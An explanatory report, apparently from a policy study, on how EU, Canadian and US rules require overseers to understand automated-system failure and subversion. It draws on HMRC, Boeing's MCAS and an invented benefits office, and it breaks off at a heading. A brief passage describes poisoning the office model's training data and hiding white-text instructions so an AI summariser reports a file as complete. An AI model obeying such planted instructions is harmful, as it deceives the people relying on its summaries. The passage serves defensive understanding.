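# Requiring people to understand how automated systems fail and how they can be subverted

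## What the requirements ask people to know

Public authorities, employers, banks and hospitals use automated systems to check benefit claims, rank job applicants, score borrowers and read medical scans. A growing number of laws, technical standards and professional codes require the people around these systems to know something about how the systems fail. Some require organisations to train their staff, some require manufacturers to document known weaknesses, and some entitle people who have lost a payment or a job offer to an explanation. All of these requirements are based on the assumption that someone who understands a system's weaknesses can catch its errors or contest them.

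The *supplier* is the organisation that builds or sells a system. An *operator* is anyone who runs or supervises it in use, and the *overseer* is the individual operator whose job is to check its outputs and override or stop it. An *affected person* is someone about whom the system produces a decision, score or action, whether or not they use it.

### Who has to know

Overseers need knowledge they can apply to a single case in a few minutes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes two groups who typically fill the role: subject experts, such as doctors, who can judge whether an output is accurate, and people trained to detect AI failures. The organisations that employ them need different knowledge, such as how often the system errs over thousands of cases, whom the errors affect, and what happens when someone changes the procedure around it. Affected people need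 to know enough to recognise a mistake in their own case and respond to it.

A British case shows what can happen when an organisation has this knowledge but stops applying it. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which also pays child benefit, began a large exercise that matched its data with Home Office travel records, without using AI, to find claimants who had left the country. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC understood that the records were not enough to establish where someone lived, partly because they show an intention to travel and may include cancelled trips. In a pilot, experienced staff had therefore checked payroll records for evidence of a UK job before contacting anyone. These staff were not available in time for the full exercise, so HMRC used temporary staff, judged the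 payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. It suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, before the payroll check.

People who flew out of Northern Ireland and returned through the Republic and across the land border now looked as if they might have emigrated. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee that 744 of the 826 claimants it queried in Northern Ireland were eligible. Over the whole exercise, the claimant was eligible in about 14,400 of 23,700 closed cases. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* mentions a woman who never took her trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. In the pilot, 61 per cent of enquiries found an ineligible claimant, compared with 39 per cent in the full exercise. The comparison is rough because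 HMRC also changed other things, including how claimants could prove their eligibility.

### How a system fails, and how someone can make it fail

A *failure mode* is a specific, recognisable way in which a system gives wrong or harmful results, together with the conditions that cause it. For example, a parent who flies out of Northern Ireland and returns by the land border appears in the travel data to have left for good. A caseworker can look for this in a file, which is why it counts as a failure mode and a general statement like "the travel data are imperfect" does not.

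Failure modes are often hard to guess. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the performance of general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks) as "jagged". Leading systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but struggled to count the objects in an image. Unlike with a human colleague, success at the hard task isn't good evidence of success at the easy one, so an overseer who judges competence by ordinary intuition will look for errors in the wrong places.

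*Subversion* means deliberately causing a system to fail or misjudge. An attacker might corrupt the data a model learns from, or craft an input that the model will misread. *Prompt injection* is a recent form in which the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. *Gaming* is milder and often legal. It means changing what a system measures about you to get a better result, without changing what the measurement is meant to assess, as when a job applicant copies phrases from the job advertisement into a CV.

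A system tends to fail in the same ways until someone changes it or its data, so an overseer can learn those ways once and keep using that knowledge. Knowledge of how a system can be subverted goes out of date even when the system stays the same, because attackers try something else when they meet a prepared overseer.

The person doing the checking has weaknesses as well. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated output too readily and to discount evidence against it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians diagnosed ruptures of a knee ligament from MRI scans, both with and without AI assistance. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with the assistance. (That is a share of the errors. It does not tell us whether the clinicians did better or worse overall with the AI.)

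Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. People make a *commission error* when they follow a system's wrong recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. People make an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software did not mark. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found automation bias in both experts and novices.

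### An invented benefits office

All of this is easier to follow in a single setting. The following office is invented, and so are its numbers.

The office receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 200 are fraudulent. A model scores every claim and flags 500 as suspected fraud. Of the flagged claims, 150 are fraudulent and 350 are honest; the other 50 fraudulent claims go through unflagged. A caseworker sees the score and the file for each flagged claim, and can dismiss the flag or uphold it. If she upholds it, the payment stops and the claimant receives a letter.

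Seven in ten of this model's flags are on honest claims, even though it is a decent model by the usual measures. It finds three quarters of the fraud and wrongly flags fewer than four honest claims in a hundred, but honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. A caseworker who does not know that most flags are wrong will probably treat a flag as much stronger evidence than it is.

The model also has a failure mode. It flags people who live in hostels, because it treats several claims from one address as a sign of fraud. The claimant in this example lives in a hostel, and if the caseworker upholds the flag despite the hostel's letter in his file, she makes a commission error. She makes an omission error if an unflagged claim with a forged tenancy agreement reaches her for some routine reason and she approves it because the model didn't flag it.

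People outside the office can also subvert its systems. The office retrains the model each year on past claims, so a fraud ring could file hundreds of small, well-documented claims to train it to treat their pattern as safe. If the office uses an AI assistant to summarise the documents that claimants upload, someone could use white text on a white page to hide an instruction to report the file as complete. And the claimant, tired of being under suspicion, might game the model by giving his sister's address for his post.

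| | How the model fails unaided | How someone can make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Caseworker** | Most flags are wrong; shared addresses trigger them; an unflagged claim may still be fraudulent; she will be inclined to agree with the score | What tampering looks like in a file, and whom to alert |
| **Office managers** | Error rates for different groups of claimants; which checks hold the errors down; what a change of data or staff does to them | Who can influence the training data; how attackers have beaten similar models; when to switch the model off |
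| **Claimant** | That a model flagged him, and on which fact; that such flags are often wrong; what evidence answers the flag, and by when | That someone could file in his name; beyond that, opinions differ |

The claimant's last cell is the problematic one because the information in it can also help people commit fraud. If the office tells him that shared addresses trigger flags, he can point to the hostel letter, but a fraud ring that reads the same notice can spread its claims over more addresses.

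### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and is, according to the National Law Review, the first AI law to apply across all sectors. It sets heavier duties where the possible harm is greater. It bans a few practices, and its heaviest duties short of a ban concern *high-risk systems*, meaning AI in uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit, policing or medical devices. The Act calls the supplier of a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". It defines *AI literacy* as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to know its risks. A duty concerning staff AI literacy has applied since February 2025.

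Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The European Commission had proposed making the start date depend on whether the standards were ready, but the Council and the Parliament insisted on fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The regulation's preamble also lists poor accuracy and attacks by third parties among the risks that the high-risk rules address, so the rules cover both failure and subversion.

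The invented office would come under the listed uses, which include AI that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. Employing a caseworker to check the flags would not take the model off the list, because human involvement has no effect on classification under the Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised by Addleshaw Goddard. The office might have longer to prepare, because the deadline for a public authority is 2 August 2030 if its model is in service before December 2027 and the design does not change significantly.

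### Training, disclosure and design

Lawmakers can impose three kinds of duty to get knowledge to the people who need it. A duty to train requires the office to teach its caseworker. A duty to disclose requires the supplier to inform the office, or the office to inform the claimant. A duty to design requires the supplier to build the model and the screen so that a caseworker can understand and correct what she sees.

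The AI Act calls for overseers of high-risk systems to remain aware of automation bias, and this one clause can involve design, on-screen information and training. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's oversight rules into practical compliance questions for hiring software built on language models. Some concern design, such as whether the system hands over to a person the cases it is likely to get wrong, or deliberately slows the user down. Others concern the information on the screen, such as confidence scores, or the training that overseers receive. An employer could do well on one of these and badly on the others. For example, a confidence score of 0.7 doesn't help an overseer who has never learned what it means.

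The 2026 amendments added a disclosure duty. When a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, it becomes the system's provider, and the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

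Any type of rule can require either an activity or a result. The benefits office can satisfy an activity rule by giving the caseworker a course, but it satisfies a result rule only if she catches errors. An inspector might check this with *seeded errors*, wrong outputs deliberately placed in her work to see whether she notices them. A written exam at the end of the course falls somewhere between the two, because it measures what she knows that day but not how she handles a flag after reviewing hundreds that month.

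The AI Act has rules of both types. Since the amendments, its literacy duty has been an activity rule, under which organisations must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. Its oversight article requires a result, that high-risk systems be "effectively overseen". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) says that a person who merely rubber-stamps outputs is present in the process but provides no meaningful oversight. Inspectors cannot easily see whether oversight is effective. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* says they can see whether the organisation appointed and trained someone, but calls this "a poor proxy". A law may therefore require a result while the authorities, for want of anything better, continue to check the activity.

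### Five views and four questions

People who accept that automated systems fail still disagree about what the law should do. Some would train caseworkers, who are often the last people able to stop a wrong decision. Advocates of supplier disclosure reply that caseworkers cannot learn what the supplier has never told their office. Others would rather inform claimants, who know their own circumstances, such as living in a hostel, and have the strongest reason to object. Critics of all these duties would keep them weak or drop them, because the costs are certain and fall most heavily on small organisations, while the benefits may be small. Some doubt that human understanding is the right safeguard and would rely instead on measures such as technical limits, outside testing, or a decision not to automate.

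Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Does training change what overseers do when an output is wrong, or only what they can say about it afterwards? Do written warnings and notices change anyone's decision? If they don't, supplier disclosures and notices to claimants are much less useful. Does publishing a system's weaknesses help attackers more than it helps the people who defend the system or are subject to it? Can a regulator distinguish an organisation whose staff understand their system from one that only has training attendance records?

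## The case for training the people who oversee automated systems

When an organisation has a person review a model's output before a decision is made, it relies on her to override the model when it is wrong. Advocates of training argue that she can do this only if she has some idea of when the model is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, she may approve everything, which only delays decisions, or override on instinct, which adds her own mistakes to the model's.

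In the invented benefits office, one piece of knowledge could make a large difference. The model flags 500 claims a month, of which 350 are honest. Suppose that 100 of the flags come from shared addresses, and that 95 of those 100 claims are honest. A caseworker who dismissed 100 flags at random would clear about 70 honest claimants and let about 30 fraudulent claims through. If she dismissed the 100 shared-address flags instead, she would clear 95 honest claimants and let 5 fraudulent claims through. (A real caseworker reads the files and does better than chance either way, so the gap would probably be smaller.)

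*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) quotes an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement. The Parliament called for human oversight "based on appropriate training", alongside safe design. It was also worried that people who leave the work to a machine miss the chance to gain experience and refine their skills. If so, organisations will have to teach staff some of what they used to learn on the job.

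Professional experience does not seem to be enough to oversee an automated system well. In a 2023 study, radiologists reading mammograms became less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, however experienced they were. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, used this example in a report, and the law firm Simmons & Simmons summarises it in *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. The firm presents it as a reason for targeted training, but the example concerns experience and does not show whether a course on the AI's weaknesses would have helped.

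### What Article 14 expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to provide high-risk systems in such a way that the people assigned to oversee them "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do five listed things. The July 2026 amendments did not change the list, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

Point (a) covers understanding the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation, so that the overseer can detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This is the closest the article comes to discussing failure modes. The caseworker would need to know that shared addresses trigger flags, and to notice if flags from one street tripled in a week. But "limitations" is a broad term. A supplier who writes that accuracy may vary with data quality has described a limitation without telling the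 caseworker what to look for in a file. She may also find it hard to monitor the system, because she sees one claim at a time and only her managers see the monthly figures.

Point (a) does not mention attacks either. The caseworker might notice that a subverted system is performing unexpectedly, but Article 14 does not require anyone to teach her what tampering looks like. The Act deals with cybersecurity in Article 15, as a property of the system.

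Under point (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system gives information or recommendations for a human decision, as the fraud model does. The word "remain" suggests that a single session in the caseworker's first week would not be enough. Point (c) is about interpreting the output correctly with the tools available, which for the caseworker means remembering that most flags are wrong.

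The last two points concern what the overseer can do. Point (d) covers deciding, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Point (e) covers intervening in its operation, or halting it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. A safe state is easy to picture for an industrial robot but less clear for a benefits model. If the caseworker halts the model mid-month, the claims it has already flagged might be paid or might wait. HMRC suspended child benefit as soon as it opened an enquiry, so freezing that process halfway would have left families without money. Someone has to decide in advance what happens to pending cases, and the caseworker has to know that decision before halting the model.

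Supporters of training would say that points (d) and (e) are of little use without the first three, because an override button only helps if the person using it can judge when to press it.

Article 14 uses the word "training" only in its fifth paragraph, which deals with remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The user organisation may not act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified it. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in 25, but if the same things fool them both, such as blurred images of people who look alike, the second check adds very little. Separate verification stops the second person copying the first but does not remove a shared weakness. Training might,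 if it covers the conditions in which the matcher tends to fail.

EU or national law can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Who supplies the trained person

Article 14 is addressed to the supplier, who can make it possible to understand the system but cannot choose the office's staff. Article 26(2) therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not change this sentence either. The requirement covers fewer people than the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which concerns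 everyone who uses AI on an organisation's behalf, but it demands more of them.

The supplier of the fraud model would therefore explain what the score means, describe the model's known weaknesses, and provide a screen where the caseworker can dismiss a flag. The office would choose the caseworker, make sure she has learned the material, and authorise her to dismiss flags without a manager's signature. Article 26(2) does not require the office to run a course, so the office could hire someone who already knows enough. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the supplier specifies.

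The preamble makes this division less clear. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces the passage on human oversight, which calls for the supplier to identify oversight measures before the system goes on sale. Where appropriate, those measures should guarantee that the overseers have the competence, training and authority for the role. A supplier can hardly guarantee this for another organisation's employees, but it could specify a minimum course and refuse to support customers who skip it. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties, so an office could not rely on this one to pass its responsibility back to the supplier.

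Suppliers will not know about some failure modes. A company that tested its model on national data may not know how it performs in a town with three large hostels, and the first person able to notice a problem there is a caseworker who keeps finding hostel letters in flagged files. Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor the system and, where relevant, to inform the supplier. This only works if caseworkers have been taught to report a run of similar wrong flags, which helps other offices as well as their own.

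The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that respond to Article 26(2) by pointing to an organisational chart and assuming that is enough. The chart shows who has authority, but not what they know.

European data protection law already creates some pressure to train overseers. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects, so organisations have a reason to show that a person really took part. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on what counts as meaningful human intervention. Digital Policy Alert reports that, under this guidance, reviewers should have adequate AI literacy, training, manageable workloads and real authority to override, and organisations should monitor how the process performs. A checklist from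 the EDPS (2026) likewise calls for training and technical safeguards to support oversight, with more formal processes where the risk is higher.

Training the reviewer does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the automated score had decisively determined the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with both oversight articles of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. If a caseworker upholds 498 of a model's 500 flags, a court might well find that the decisions are automated, even if the caseworker has passed every course.

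### Awareness of a bias, and responsibility for it

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Their main criticism is that it explicitly gives the supplier the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. Psychologists have linked the bias to how the screen is designed and presents information, but also to tiredness, workload, the difficulty of the task, and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The supplier controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation decides how many flags a caseworker has to review each day.

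A supplier may also read the duty as a requirement only to notify, and think a paragraph on automation bias in the manual is enough. Even if the caseworker reads the paragraph and believes it, awareness is only one way to reduce the bias, and perhaps not the best. Halving her daily quota might make her less inclined to accept wrong flags without making her more aware of the bias, yet point (b) mentions only awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law limits the possible remedies for no good reason.

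Their own paper contains much of the reply. The Act doesn't define the "necessary" competence, training and support in Article 26(2), and they argue that the article should be interpreted together with Article 14. Read that way, it also requires user organisations to enable awareness of automation bias, as far as those organisations control its causes. They add that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that nobody absorbs should not count as compliance. The requirement of "support" strengthens the case, because an overseer with sixty flags to clear before five o'clock arguably lacks the support she needs.

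This is a reasonable reading, though the two scholars claim only that it is possible and, in their view, plausible. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so no court has tested it. It would make someone responsible for the caseworker's workload, but it would also give two organisations overlapping duties. If she upholds the flag on the hostel resident when it is her fifty-eighth file of the day, the supplier can point to the warning in its manual and the office can point to her training certificate, and it may be unclear which of them broke the law.

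Proving that the bias played any part would be even harder. Psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions under controlled conditions, but a legal case may depend on a single decision. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseer had learned about the bias or check the time stamps on her decisions for signs of inattention.

Some decisions also have no agreed right answer to compare with the overseer's. In an example from earlier work, hiring software selects three of ten female candidates and four of ten male ones. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the supplier's fairness threshold of 80 per cent, but the employer may still judge the process fair because the difference is one person. An overseer who accepts the result may have deferred to the software or made a defensible judgement, and it is hard to tell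 which.

Training on automation bias can also go too far. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that suppliers may therefore have an incentive to push overseers towards rejecting outputs too often, which harms the user organisation and sometimes the people concerned. In the benefits office, a caseworker who has learned only that most flags are wrong could dismiss all 500 and be right 70 per cent of the time. She would be right more often than a colleague who upholds every flag, but she would let through all 150 fraudulent claims that the model had caught. She also needs to know which flags tend to be wrong.

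They propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that suppliers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with it. This would avoid writing one theory of the bias into law. But they also say that the psychology is still unsettled about causes and remedies, and a small council or clinic would have to follow it unless the standard came with a checklist. The Act also lets suppliers assess for themselves whether certain systems in the listed areas pose no significant risk. Article 14 would not apply to the systems they exempt this way, although people may over-rely on those too.

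### How other training duties are worded

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required federal departments to provide "adequate employee training in the design, function, and implementation" of a system, so that staff could review, explain and oversee it. The amount of training depended on the system's impact, rated from I to IV. Level I required no training, and Level II required only documentation on the system's design and functionality. Level III required staff to complete courses, and Level IV required recurring courses and a way to verify that staff had completed them.

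The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025. The list of main improvements in the government's *Progress on AI in government* covers transparency, senior accountability, testing and monitoring, but does not mention training. The government's earlier consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), had proposed training for every employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions relating to a system, even at Level I. The content would have depended on the employee's role, with technical subjects such as machine learning added at the top two levels. But the draft left out the means of verifying that employees had completed the training.

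In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in 2025, governs how federal agencies use AI. For high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, agencies must provide "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators". Operators should learn to interpret the output, act on it and manage the associated risks, through training specific to the system and the way the agency uses it. Point (a) of Article 14 implies that the training must be specific, but the memorandum states it explicitly, which rules out a generic online course on responsible AI.

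The memorandum gives less detail on what operators should learn. The text it replaced, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), cited automation bias as an example of the problems training should combat. M-25-21 keeps most of the clause but drops the example. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB and, as far as the law allows, publish a summary.

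Which systems a training requirement covers matters as much as what the training teaches. M-25-21 excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A US agency that copied HMRC's data-matching exercise, which used no AI, would probably not have to train its staff under the memorandum. The Canadian directive covers any tool used to make or assist an administrative decision, including simple rule-based tools, so it would have covered the same exercise.

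California's privacy rules on automated decisions give private businesses until January 2027 to comply. They do not require a training course. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, considers it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses therefore have a reason to describe their reviewers as knowledgeable.

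Washington State's 2020 facial recognition law requires state and local agencies to periodically train everyone who operates a facial recognition service or processes personal data obtained from it. The training covers the service's capabilities and limitations, how to interpret and act on its output, and, where relevant, the requirement for meaningful human review.

US Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, applies to people who expect an opponent to interfere with their equipment. The January 2023 version requires training that enables operators and commanders to understand how a system works, what it can do and what its limitations are in realistic conditions, including how an adversary's actions might affect it.

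| Text | Who must be trained | On what | Failure modes named? | Subversion named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers of high-risk systems | Capacities and limitations, automation bias, reading the output, overriding and stopping | Only as "limitations" and "anomalies" | No |
| Canada's directive, 2023 version | Staff who review, explain and oversee a system, from Level II | Its design, function and implementation | No | No |
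| US memorandum M-25-21 | Operators of high-impact AI | Interpreting and acting on the output, managing risks | Only as "risks" | No |
| California privacy rules | No training duty; the reviewer must have the knowledge | Interpreting and using the output | No | No |
| Washington State law | Operators, and people who process the data | Capabilities and limitations, acting on the output, human review | Only as "limitations" | No |
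| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Operators and commanders | Functioning, capabilities and limitations in realistic conditions | Only as "limitations" | Yes, as adversary action |

None of the six requires anyone to teach specific failure modes. This may be sensible, since lawmakers cannot list the weaknesses of systems that do not exist yet, but the useful part of the training then depends on what the supplier discloses and what the organisation finds out for itself. The omission also makes a superficial audit easy. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) includes a sample checklist item on whether the overseer has received adequate training to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and an office could tick that box after a half-day course that never mentioned hostels.

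The benefits caseworker would learn the most under wording like that of Directive 3000.09. Her office would have to prepare her for her working conditions, including incomplete files and month-end backlogs, and for people who want to deceive the system. Because prompt injection is a risk, she would learn to open the original when the AI assistant describes a two-page file as complete. If a fraud ring tried to corrupt the training data, the pattern would be spread over a year of claims and dozens of caseworkers. She could do little about it, so that subject belongs in her managers' training.

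The Canadian text of 2023 is at the other extreme. Level I requires no training and is for decisions with little or no impact, so stopping someone's benefits would be hard to place there. Level II is for effects that are likely to be reversible and short-term, and an office that repays wrongly stopped benefits within a few weeks might argue that it belongs there. The caseworker would then receive a document on the model's design and functionality. It might list forty variables, including the number of claims per address, and she would have to work out what that one means for a man with a letter from a hostel. If he loses his bed because the rent is late, the effect is neither short-term nor easy to reverse, and the office should have chosen Level III, which requires the caseworker to complete a course and a person to make the final decision.

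## The case for making suppliers disclose how their systems fail

An office cannot train its staff on a weakness it does not know about. Suppose the company that built the fraud model noticed during testing that shared addresses trigger false flags, and told nobody. Even if the office ran an excellent course on automation bias, the caseworker would still have to discover the address problem herself, after months of reading hostel letters. Staff at every other office that bought the model would have to do the same.

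Advocates of disclosure argue that the supplier usually learns of a system's failures first and can most easily tell others about them. It designed the system, holds the test results, and hears from all its customers. It also has a reason to withhold what it knows, because a list of weaknesses makes a product harder to sell and may commit the buyer to more training. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, find that users' misunderstanding of a system's limits contributes significantly to harm, and conclude that suppliers must invest in communicating clearly about their systems.

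### The Boeing 737 MAX

The standard example is the Boeing 737 MAX. It had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing wanted the aircraft to handle like its predecessors, so it added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

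MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft has a sensor for this on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them on each flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To stop it for good, they had to cut power to the stabiliser's motor and turn a wheel by hand.

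Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, apart from an entry in the list of abbreviations. It reasoned that pilots already had a procedure for a "runaway" stabiliser, one that moves when it should not, and did not need to know the cause. But the procedure described continuous movement, whereas MCAS stopped and started, and the faulty sensor set off other alarms at the same time. Boeing also learned in 2017 that a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft, but told the airlines only after the first crash.

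Boeing had a commercial reason to keep the differences small. It had promised airlines an update that would need little extra pilot training, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The US House transportation committee found in 2020 that Boeing had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

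Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. An angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high, which caused MCAS, an automated flight control system, to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed over the controls. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut the power to the motor that MCAS used to move the stabilizer and landed safely, but they did not mention this step in their report, so the next crew didn't learn of it.

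Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. By then Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin about the false readings and told them that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The second crash complicates the case for disclosure because it came after the warning bulletin. Advocates can fairly reply that the bulletin was late and that nobody had required pilots to practise the procedure in a simulator, but this implies that disclosure may achieve little without training. AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* mentions that investigators looked beyond MCAS to certification and the crews' performance, and that later US recommendations addressed how crews respond to several cockpit alerts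 at once.

Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle became too high. The FAA also required every 737 MAX pilot to practise in a simulator how to recover from a runaway stabiliser, turn the wheel by hand, and take off with a falsely high sensor reading. Because the FAA imposed the redesign and the training together, the aircraft's later record cannot show how much the training contributed to its safety.

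### What Congress required, and how the prosecution ended

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires makers of large aircraft to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including what the system is for, how it works and how it can fail. Makers must also disclose when an aircraft needs software to correct handling that would otherwise be unacceptable, which closely describes the role of MCAS.

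The Act also requires the maker to tell the FAA if it later discovers something that would materially change its submission. The FAA must make sure that the flight manual describes the system and explains what pilots should do when it fails. A maker that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is the same amount as the Southwest discount on one aircraft.

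The 2020 Act makes the supplier identify specific failure modes, which the training rules leave out, and puts them in the document pilots learn from. This is easier in aviation than in most fields because one regulator approves every design and pilots have to train on an aircraft type before they fly it. By contrast, no authority reads a fraud model's manual before an office starts using the model.

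In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by withholding information about MCAS from the FAA group that helped decide how much training pilots needed. The department agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. (A jury acquitted a former Boeing technical pilot of related fraud charges in 2022.) In 2024 prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal.

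After a change of administration, the department dropped its demand for a guilty plea in May 2025. Under the new deal, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million fine, put $444.5 million into a fund for victims' families, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality (Newsmax, *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). O'Connor thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but he dismissed the charge that November because he believed he had no authority to refuse. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026. In May it declined to rehear the families' appeals (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

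Boeing paid heavily, but no court convicted it, and the case took five years. A regulator that relies on fraud law also has to show that a company deceived someone, whereas under a specific duty to disclose, the regulator has to show only that the company knew of a failure mode and did not disclose it.

### Article 13 of the AI Act

For software like the fraud model, the nearest European equivalent is Article 13 of the AI Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to provide "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions for use. The instructions must state the system's purpose, the accuracy the supplier found in testing, and how the supplier measured it. They must also cover any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy, and any that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, including through foreseeable misuse.

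The wording about circumstances is the part that could help the caseworker. A supplier that knew about shared addresses would hardly satisfy it by writing "Accuracy may vary with data quality." But the wording covers only what the supplier knows or could foresee, and a supplier that tests less will know less. The Act partly addresses this with separate duties to test systems and manage their risks.

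Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for the specific groups on whom the organisation will use it. Suppose that 200 of the month's honest claims in the invented office come from shared addresses, such as hostels. The model flags 95 of them, or nearly half, and 255 of the other 9,600, or less than 3 per cent. A supplier could accurately report an overall rate of 3.6 per cent without disclosing that honest claimants at shared addresses are about 18 times as likely to be flagged as other honest claimants.

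"Where appropriate" gives the supplier some discretion. It will probably think of men and women, or of age groups, but may never consider people in hostels. An office familiar with its claimants can ask for the figure before it signs the contract, but only if someone there suspects the problem.

Suppliers give the instructions to the organisation, and Article 13 does not require a version that a caseworker could read in five minutes. The Act's preamble does encourage suppliers to include examples of a system's limitations where appropriate. One example about a hostel letter would probably help the caseworker more than a page of metrics.

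### A label for hospital software

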